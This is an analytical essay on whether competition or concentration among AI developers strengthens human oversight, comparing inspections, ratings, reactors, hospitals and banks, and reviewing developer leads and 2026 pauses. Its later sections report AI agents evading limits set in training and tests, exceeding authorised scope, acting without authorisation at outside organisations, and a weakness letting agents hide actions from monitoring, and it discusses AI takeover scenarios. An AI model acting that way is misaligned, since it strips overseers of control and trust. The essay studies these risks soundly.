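In the worked market, suppose a single project provides the service without human approval at a cost of 40 a unit and licenses it to many competing resellers with no other costs. Competition among the resellers pushes the price down to the licence fee, but the project chooses that fee and earns the most by setting it at 70 a unit.

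| | Price to buyers | Units sold | Project's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project sells directly | 70 | 30 | 900 |
| One project, many resellers, free to set its fee | 70 | 30 | 900 |
| One project, many resellers, fee capped at 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Many projects | 40 | 60 | 0 |

Resale by many firms therefore gives buyers nothing unless a rule also caps the fee. With the cap, buyers do as well as they would with many projects. But the single project would gain 900 a year if the cap were removed, so it could afford to spend a great deal on persuading officials to remove it. If one of many projects raised its fee to 70 on its own, it would sell nothing. On access and price, then, Hadshar and Davidson are right that competition is harder to undo than policy.

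The result is the opposite for human approval. In the same market, competition forced out every firm that paid for approval, because buyers couldn't tell approved units from the rest. Competition protects only what buyers can recognise and will pay for. Hadshar and Davidson attach this condition to their hope that rival developers will compete to be safer. Rivals could expose a hidden loyalty if the evidence convinced customers, but customers can't see how carefully a reviewer reads.

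Competition among AI developers also depends on policy more than the answer suggests. A developer could use AI to speed up its own research and pull so far ahead that effective competition ended, even if no law were repealed. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight of the leader, cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and requiring it to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of systems trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. A powerful leader would have the same reason to fight these rules as a single project would have to fight a cap on its fee, but it would find this harder while it still had strong competitors lobbying to keep them.

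For years, the law did not stop the Robodebt scheme, which showed how weak a rule can be inside a monopoly. The courts, journalists and royal commission that eventually helped to end or expose the scheme did not get their power from the department, so they could act when its internal checks failed.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if progress were fast enough, the first project to reach AGI might gain so large an advantage that it became a world government in practice. The note argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project than for one company or state. A company would by default align its AGI to its chief executive or owners. In a coalition, if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The arrangement would also be temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate it after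 a fixed number of years.

This separates the number of projects from the number of people who control them, a distinction that the argument over one project or several can hide. A coalition also has a stronger check than an ordinary internal rule, because its members keep their own armies and some may control parts of the semiconductor supply chain. But this protection could fail when people needed it most, because the note also suggests that superintelligent AI might let the project disarm every other military power. Forethought presents this work as unfinished and does not claim that a coalition would be best all things considered.

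### One centre of AI power or many

Having several AI projects may not spread power very widely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. Businesses have some influence because they can switch between these companies. But the members of three boards are still a very small share of humanity, and a fault in one company's service could affect many of its customers at once.

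Having many AI systems creates another danger. Kulveit and colleagues stress that power may pass to the systems themselves rather than to a small group of humans. In a blog post from January 2026, Beren describes how competition could cause this, much as it could push firms to remove human oversight. An AI system that spends part of its resources on helping people grows more slowly than one that spends everything on growth. Even if most systems start out serving human interests, the others may gradually outgrow them.

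Another advantage of having many systems, according to Beren, is that people can learn from mistakes. If the first powerful AI has bad goals but cannot dominate the world, developers can do better with the next one, whereas a single dominant AI would allow only one attempt. He thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to make GPT-4 safe without seeing it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that work fairly well.

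The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many superintelligent AIs would be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI takes control, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would share human values, and people might survive by forming alliances, as small states do.

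Their conclusion depends on how many friendly AIs humanity needs. With three AIs whose values are independent of one another, the chance that at least one is friendly is 27%, compared with 10% for a single AI. The chance that at least two are friendly is only 2.8%, so if people need a majority, a single AI gives them better odds. If all three come from similar training and share the same flaws, they are friendly or unfriendly together, and the chance is 10% whether people need one friendly AI or a majority. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that lasting wars between AIs could kill people who took no side.

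Whether many centres can last depends on the leader's head start. In the simplest model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first AI tries to disable the second, which tries to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if

*A* < *L* + *D*

where *A* is the time it needs to prepare an attack, *L* is its lead and *D* is the time its rival needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, the rival survives a lead of two weeks but not one of two months. The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, and a human leader might choose not to. But the same inequality shows when people in control of the leading AI would be able to disable their rivals if they wanted to.

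This conflicts with the race models, in which a longer lead lets the front-runner take more care. A lead that gives a developer time for testing and human review could also give it time to overpower everyone else. The two effects may begin at different lead lengths, so policy could in principle aim for a lead long enough for caution but too short for domination. In the example, that lead would have to be less than 20 days, which is not much time for safety research. If defence instead took 10 days and attack took a year, the leader could be 11 months ahead and still be unable to end the competition. The case for allowing one developer a long lead therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes attack or defence easier, which nobody yet knows.

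## What other industries show about competition and safeguards

No published study appears to measure whether firms with fewer rivals keep more human oversight of AI. Such a study would need records of who reviewed what at many firms, and a change in competition that the firms did not cause. Other industries offer something close to both, so economists have tested whether competition weakens safeguards such as vehicle inspections and reactor maintenance.

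The closest work on AI, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), is an economic model in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms that sell services built on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the benefits of its safety work. These results weigh against the argument that market dominance helps preserve safeguards, but the paper covers risks such as toxic output, malicious use and misinformation, not human approval of an AI system's actions.

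### Inspectors who need customers

The best evidence that competition can erode a safeguard comes from vehicle inspections in New York State. Private garages test whether a car's emissions controls work, and many also repair cars. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed all 28 million computerised tests that 11,423 stations carried out between 2007 and 2010.

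The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by being lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. A car such as a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needs more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and about $1,100 of that is gross margin. An honest inspector therefore risks losing that margin over a test that brings in $27 at most.

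Bennett and colleagues found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only about 7% of cars failed, so with one more rival, roughly one in 80 of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising with each further rival, up to the fifth or sixth.

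Areas with many testing stations might have better-kept cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before a test, but this also resets some of the indicators that show whether the car's computer has finished checking itself. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made this kind of cheating harder. Competition from nearby stations raised the pass rate for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. It also didn't raise pass rates at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, or for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around.

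New stations responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established stations did. Around 40% of new stations closed within a year, so they needed customers quickly and had less to lose if the state later took away their licence.

Bennett and colleagues say they cannot definitively interpret the results as causal, because stations choose where to open. The effect is also modest. They estimate that if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure, adding about 2% to the roughly 2 million that did. Earlier studies of older testing methods estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. If fraud is anywhere near as common in the newer tests, nearby rivals account for only a small part of it. But the comparison probably understates the effect of competition. A station with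 no rival within 0.2 miles is not a monopoly, because drivers can go further for an easier test.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose bonds they rate pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings in industries where Fitch grew quickly with their ratings in industries where it grew slowly.

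As Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose, and those ratings explained bond yields and predicted default less well. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Accounting figures predicted default as well as before, so companies had not simply become harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, which competition reduces.

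This finding is less secure than the one on emissions. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined it, tried to rule out hidden differences between industries that could affect both Fitch's share and the ratings, and found no evidence that Fitch's growth had inflated ratings. The effect may also depend on which rival gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained it. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

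Car manufacturers, like inspectors, cheat on emissions tests. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected the tests and changed how the cars ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that measured carmakers' real emissions and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. Carmakers set their own prices, so competition can encourage cheating even when the government does not fix prices. Volkswagen cheated even though it was one of the largest carmakers in the world.

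### Scientists racing to be first

Unlike garages, companies developing AI compete partly to be first. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, also race to be first, and they deposit their results in a public database that scores the technical quality of each one. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this database to compare structures that looked likely to attract many citations with structures that looked unlikely to.

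Structures at the 90th percentile of expected citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists completed these promising structures more than two months sooner, and the finished structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

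Structures of promising proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to study. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups in the same field whose task was to map many kinds of protein, and who cared less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's promise in these groups than among other scientists, as one would expect if racing caused much of the decline.

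Anyone could check this safeguard by looking up a structure's quality score, yet scientists hurried because journals and employers rewarded being first. The reward did not have to be large to have this effect. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention than the winners.

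Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming a typical replication cost of $120,000 per structure. With higher and lower replication costs, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. An AI developer that cut its checks could sometimes repair the damage in the same way, by withdrawing a faulty system and releasing a better one, but it could not do so after a catastrophe.

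### Reactors that lose money when they stop

American nuclear power provides the best-known evidence on the other side. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of the country's commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies selling electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors, before and after the change, with those that stayed under price regulation.

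In Hausman's sample, the reactors exposed to competition had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. In a summary for the London School of Economics, she cautions that the safety estimates are noisy because such incidents are rare, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophic accident.

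Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor soon stops running. If a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, each day of unplanned shutdown costs its owner $480,000. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to worry about this loss than a company that depends on the market price. Competition gave the new owners a reason to maintain their reactors well because maintenance kept them running.

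The explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that the result might disappear if safety rules became weaker, because limited liability means owners would not pay for most of the damage from a disaster. The result might also not hold at a plant about to close, whose owner would have little future profit to protect.

The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they regarded as errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in a *Comment*. But even Lei and Tsai did not find the feared decline in safety.

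As competition changed, ownership also became more concentrated because a few companies bought many of the reactors. Specialist managers may have run the reactors better. Coal plants in India suggest that management alone can make a difference. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a study of Indian states that handed their coal plants to separately managed companies. Forced outages fell by 25%, although the state still owned the companies. The American evidence therefore shows that competitive firms can maintain a safeguard, but not that competition improved it.

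### Hospitals under two sets of rules

England's National Health Service tried hospital competition twice, under different rules. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from public bodies and family doctors, and could negotiate prices. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that this competition increased deaths after heart attacks. Buyers could observe prices and waiting times much more easily than death rates. Hospitals facing competition shortened their waiting times, but they seem to have saved money on care that buyers could not easily judge.

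In 2006 the government gave NHS patients in England a choice of hospital for planned treatment, at prices it set. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals before and after the reform according to how concentrated their local markets were. Where patients had more hospitals to choose from, deaths fell more and patients went home sooner, with no increase in the cost of treatment.

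Heart-attack patients usually arrive by ambulance and do not choose their hospital, so their death rate is a sign of how well the hospital is run. The areas with the most competition are mostly cities, where other changes might have helped. But the contrast with the 1990s suggests that competition can make care better or worse in the same country, depending on what buyers can compare.

New York's garages also competed at fixed prices, but with the opposite result. When prices are fixed, rivals can't cut quality in order to charge less, so they compete on whatever else customers value. For patients that includes surviving their treatment, but the owner of a polluting car values a garage that will pass it.

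### Banks with something to lose

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks reckless. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) proposed that a bank protected from competition is careful because its owners would lose a valuable charter, the licence to operate, if it failed. Most of its customers, by contrast, would be repaid by deposit insurance.

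Suppose a bank can take a gamble with a 50% chance of earning its owners 60 and a 50% chance of ruining the bank and destroying the value of its charter. If the charter is worth 100, the owners lose 20 on average by gambling, so they refuse. If competition cuts the charter's value to 40, they gain 10 on average and accept. Keeley found that American banks with a higher market value relative to their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. He argued that growing competition had eroded the value of bank charters and encouraged risk-taking in the 1980s.

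Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) replied, in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, that borrowers choose some of a bank's risks. A bank with little competition charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger risks to pay it. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two arguments in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* Higher interest rates make more borrowers default, but the borrowers who repay give the bank more income to cover its losses. In their model, a bank's risk of failure can fall as the first few rivals enter and then rise as more arrive.

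Later tests lean towards Keeley but don't settle the matter. In *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?*, Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) studied Spanish banks. They found that risk did not simply rise or fall with market concentration, but that banks able to charge further above their costs for loans took less risk. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) studied the gradual removal of barriers to banking between American states and found that banks exposed to more competition became riskier.

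The Spanish results suggest that a firm's market share is not a reliable guide to its caution. In Keeley's account, banks were careful because they had profits they would lose by failing. A bank can have such profits in a fragmented market and lack them in a concentrated one. A very large bank may also expect the government to rescue it, in which case its owners would lose less from failure than the value of its charter suggests.

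### What separates the cases

The evidence does not support a general rule that competition either weakens or strengthens safeguards. For each case, the table shows what customers wanted, what they could observe, and who suffered when the safeguard failed.

| Case | Could paying customers see the safeguard? | Did they want it? | Who bore most of the harm? | Price | Safeguard as competition grew |
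|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | They saw the result | No | The public | Fixed | Weaker |
| Credit ratings | They saw the rating | Not if it lowered their rating | Investors | Set by agencies | Weaker, but disputed |
| Protein structures | Yes, through quality scores | Less than speed | Later researchers | None | Weaker |
| American reactors | Hardly | It made no difference to the electricity | The owner in a shutdown, the public in a disaster | Set by the market | No worse, perhaps stronger |
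| English hospitals, 1990s | Hardly | Yes | Patients | Negotiated | Weaker |
| English hospitals, after 2006 | Partly | Yes | Patients | Fixed | Stronger |
| Banks | Partly | Insured depositors had little reason to care | The deposit insurer and the public | Set by the market | Usually weaker, but disputed |

Competition gives a firm more reason to do what its customers reward. This strengthens a safeguard when customers want it and can tell whether they are getting it. It weakens a safeguard when customers would rather avoid it, as car owners would, or when they can compare prices and speed but not the level of care. As the protein structures example shows, people also have to act on what they see.

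The reactors are an exception, since buyers of electricity neither saw nor rewarded maintenance. Their owners had another reason to be careful because a failure stopped production. A strong regulator can give firms that lack such a reason one by making them bear a loss when they harm other people. New York inspected its stations, and in 2010 it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but leniency was still profitable enough that some stations cheated.

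A penalty works best on a firm that expects to survive long enough to suffer it. New garages, banks with worthless charters and reactors close to retirement all have little future profit to lose. This evidence favours concentration, since a secure firm usually has more to lose, but the firm must still face a real prospect of losing its profits if it fails.

### Applying this to human oversight of AI

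Human oversight of AI has more in common with the cases in which competition did harm, though this is an untested inference from other industries. A client can see the accounts an AI system prepares, but not whether the accountant who signed them read them carefully. Firms would then compete on price and speed, as English hospitals did in the 1990s, and save money by having accountants spend less time reading.

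Customers may even prefer no human approval. Someone applying for a loan may want a quick yes more than a careful decision, much as a driver wants a pass. In the worked example, a firm saves 10 a unit by dropping approval. If buyers would also pay 3 more for faster service, the firm gains 13 a unit. A regulator that caught one unapproved unit in every 100 would need to fine the firm 1,300 for each one it caught to remove that gain. The same fine would deter both a monopolist and a competing firm, provided that each could pay it and expected to still be in business when it was imposed.

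Some uses of AI are more like a nuclear reactor. If an AI system that controls a factory makes an error and stops the production line, the owner loses money at once and, in a competitive market, can rarely pass the loss on to customers. Competition could then strengthen oversight, as long as human checks prevent more stoppages than they cause. The owner would have no such reason to guard against errors that harm only strangers, such as a release of pollution that nobody traces to the factory.

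These differences matter more for policy than the number of firms does. A patient choosing between hospitals might value a radiologist who checks the AI, and publishing a measure of missed diagnoses could help hospitals that check carefully attract more patients. Publishing only the number of scans signed by a human would be less useful, because a hospital could raise that number by having its radiologists sign without looking.

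Outside auditors of AI systems could face the same temptation as garages and rating agencies. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, a developer that expects a harsh report can look for a more lenient auditor, and each new auditor gives it another option. Having many auditors could therefore be worse for safety than having few, whatever the number of developers. Evidence on credit ratings suggests that regulators can limit this effect, but also that a conflict of interest exists before any new competitor enters.

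The protein races are the closest comparison for AI developers. They support the concern that being close to a rival makes people hurry, even when others can measure the quality of their work. But that pressure can be reduced without a merger, since the publicly funded groups were more careful with promising proteins even though they still had competitors.

A small increase in concentration may not relieve the pressure much either. In New York, the first nearby rival had the largest effect on a station's pass rate, which suggests that going from six competitors to four would change less than going from two to one. In Gan's model of AI development, most of the reduction in risk likewise comes from removing the last rivals. Garages and AI developers have little else in common, so the similarity is only suggestive, but in both cases the large benefit requires something close to a monopoly.

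## How AI developers have used a lead

AI developers provide some evidence on whether an organisation with slack uses it for oversight. A few have been well ahead of their rivals, others have been even with theirs, and two have written down what they would do in each position.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, combines language models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that the lead had changed hands 17 times by the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

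A median of seven weeks at the top means that a typical leading model was about seven weeks ahead of the next one on the day of its release, and that the gap then shrank to nothing. A company's lead may be longer, because the median is for individual models and a company can replace its own best model before a rival passes it. The index also leaves out any stronger system that a developer is still testing in private. Leads between countries have been longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

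The industry is therefore highly concentrated, but its main firms are close to neck-and-neck, the position in which the inverted-U model gives a firm the most reason to innovate. Dafoe's definition of competitive pressure shows how little a lead of seven weeks helps. In Gan's scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and other head starts change the odds at the same rate. If *p* is the resulting chance of winning, comparing *p*(1 − *p*) with its value at even odds gives the pressure that remains:

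| Head start over one rival | Chance of winning | Remaining pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Seven weeks | 53% | over 99% |
| Three months | 56% | 99% |
| One year | 71% | 82% |
| Three years | 94% | 24% |

Even a lead as long as GPT-4's removes less than a fifth of the pressure. These figures depend on how much each month matters in Gan's scenario. If a month mattered more, a given lead would bring more relief, but evenly matched rivals would also be under more pressure.

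### Whether the industry tends towards monopoly

Leads could lengthen if AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. Training such a model is very expensive but answering each query costs little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. A company can also reuse its work across several models, and a newcomer has to find scarce data, computing power and experts. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models.

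Vipra and Korinek also thought that a concentrated industry might take fuller account of the dangers, but they didn't rely on this. If the whole economy used one or two models, a single flaw could do damage everywhere, and the developers might gain too much influence over their regulators. They therefore wanted regulators to set safety and quality standards for the leading developers, much as they do for public utilities.

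Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that other companies can match a leading model six months later for a fraction of the cost, though only three companies, or perhaps "three and a half", train the very best models. Suppose a leader spends €1 billion on a model and a follower matches it six months later for €100 million. Competition then pushes the price towards the cost of running the models, so the leader has about six months to earn back its €1 billion.

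Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base protects a leader. Legal scholars had worried that a company with more users would collect more data, build better models and so attract still more users. But recent progress has depended more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need good virtual environments for this practice more than they need records of what users typed.

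In one future that Goldstein and Salib sketch, AI companies have huge revenues, very thin profit margins and no monopoly power. Such companies would have little to spare for careful testing or anything else. Since 2024, leads have been short, which fits Goldstein and Salib's account, and there have been few firms, which fits Vipra and Korinek's. This weakens the hope that concentration will make developers more cautious.

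### Google and OpenAI when they were ahead

In 2022, Google looked much like the dominant firm in the argument. It had led web search for years, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a model that could hold an open-ended conversation, but let only a limited group of outsiders try it. Its managers explained in December 2022 that a mistake would harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

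By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Google soon changed course. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, New York Times, 2023) reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and had created a faster process for approving AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

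Alba and Love (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* that Jen Gennai, who led responsible innovation at Google, had overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone and that senior leaders had chosen to release Bard as a limited experiment. On either account, Google released Bard after its own reviewers had checked it and warned that it was not ready.

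Google's early caution supports the idea that a dominant firm can wait without losing much, though waiting also suited its business. A chatbot that answers questions directly can replace searches and the adverts beside them, so Arrow's replacement effect could explain much of the delay. Google became less cautious after ChatGPT entered the market and threatened its monopoly, even though Google still handled the great majority of the world's web searches.

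OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 is a better example of a leader taking its time. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks, OpenAI described how outside experts had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and said it had spent months on this work partly because of the danger of a race between developers. OpenAI had also asked forecasters what would slow such a race. They expected a further six-month delay to help, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without one. Microsoft had already been running the model in its Bing search engine for five weeks by then.

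OpenAI could not have known in 2022 that its lead would last a year. While it was taking its time testing GPT-4, it released ChatGPT, which set off the rush at Google.

Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that some testers of later models had less than a week for their checks, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient testing, some of it automated. Both explanations may be true. Still, OpenAI tested for longer when it was further ahead, and this is the closest the industry has to a before-and-after comparison.

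### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic has come close to writing the argument for a lead into company policy. Its earlier rules on catastrophic risk included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company had also promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the promise to delay depends on competitors.

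Anthropic's main promise is to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". For now, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

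Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Polborn's model includes the same reasoning. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

With leads as short as those on Epoch AI's index, the promise would rarely require a long delay. Suppose Anthropic needed six months to make its case for safety and a rival was seven weeks behind. The promise might not apply, because the rival would "soon" have such a model. If it did apply, it would delay Anthropic by seven weeks at most. Anthropic also would not have to wait if it lacked clear evidence of its lead.

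Anthropic also promises to delay, even without a lead, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk. The delay would last until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. One close competitor with weak or secret safeguards would therefore release Anthropic from both promises.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. It added a sentence saying so in April, which it called a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover. If managers cite rivals as a reason to go ahead and that reasoning plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision.

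The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author pushed for the new version, points out that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But the author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the common impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not.

OpenAI's rule for changing its safeguards depends on what a rival does rather than on how far ahead OpenAI is. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards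 "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

The last condition sets a minimum, but its level depends on the rival. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet once the rival has acted, because a second dangerous system may add less risk than the first did. The public announcement may therefore protect people more than either of these conditions, since outsiders could object to the decision and ask for the evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the rule may change.

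Both companies evidently believe that rivals limit how careful they can be, which supports the claim that competition creates pressure. Their policies are weaker evidence of what either would do with a long lead, because a promise is easy to make when the company is unlikely to have to keep it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had no such lead in 2026, but both stopped some of their most important work that year after incidents in which AI agents got around limits the companies had set for them during tests and training.

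| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
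| OpenAI, from September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, describes the August pauses. It designates a new model, Astra, as the company's first with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, a level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, so the pauses did not keep it off the market for long. Anthropic described its own measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

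The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. OpenAI used the time to look for and repair weaknesses in its defences, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a related reason. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

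Rivals kept releasing models during those 11 days. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Developers finish training a model before they launch it, so these dates do not show whether either company had slowed its training. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in the same month that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

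The pauses count against the view that developers in a close race cannot risk stopping, but a short pause barely lowers a developer's chance of winning. In Gan's scenario, if rivals level with OpenAI had continued at full speed during its 11-day pause, OpenAI's chance of beating any one of them would have fallen from 50% to about 49.3%. A year's pause would have cut it to 29%.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. Agents that ignore their limits can harm the company that runs them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its position was like that of the American reactor owners. A developer has less reason to pause over a danger that would fall mainly on others or is not yet apparent.

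A permanent safeguard is a harder test than a pause. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. If that applied to all of the company's work, and computing power were what limited its progress, ten months of work would take twelve. OpenAI would fall two months further behind an unmonitored rival every year, which is longer than the seven weeks a typical model stays in the lead. If a rival is about to overtake OpenAI, whether the company keeps this monitoring will be better evidence than the 11 days in September. However, monitoring by software is not the same as people checking what the AI does.

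### How much a few cases can show

Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from the companies, which have good reason to present the pauses as responsible. Independent reviewers have seen some of the evidence. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

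The public record probably also overrepresents pauses relative to cuts in safety work, because a developer wants people to know about a pause after a widely reported incident but has no reason to announce that it shortened a test. Criddle's account of OpenAI's shorter testing came from people familiar with the work, and Alba and Love's account of Bard came from employees. Reporters may never have heard about similar decisions at other companies.

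OpenAI's lead shrank between GPT-4's testing and the shorter tests of 2025, but that may not be the only reason the tests got shorter. Testing tools also improved over that period, and the company had more experience with earlier models. No developer has yet had a lead it could be sure of keeping for years, so none of these cases shows how a secure leader would behave.

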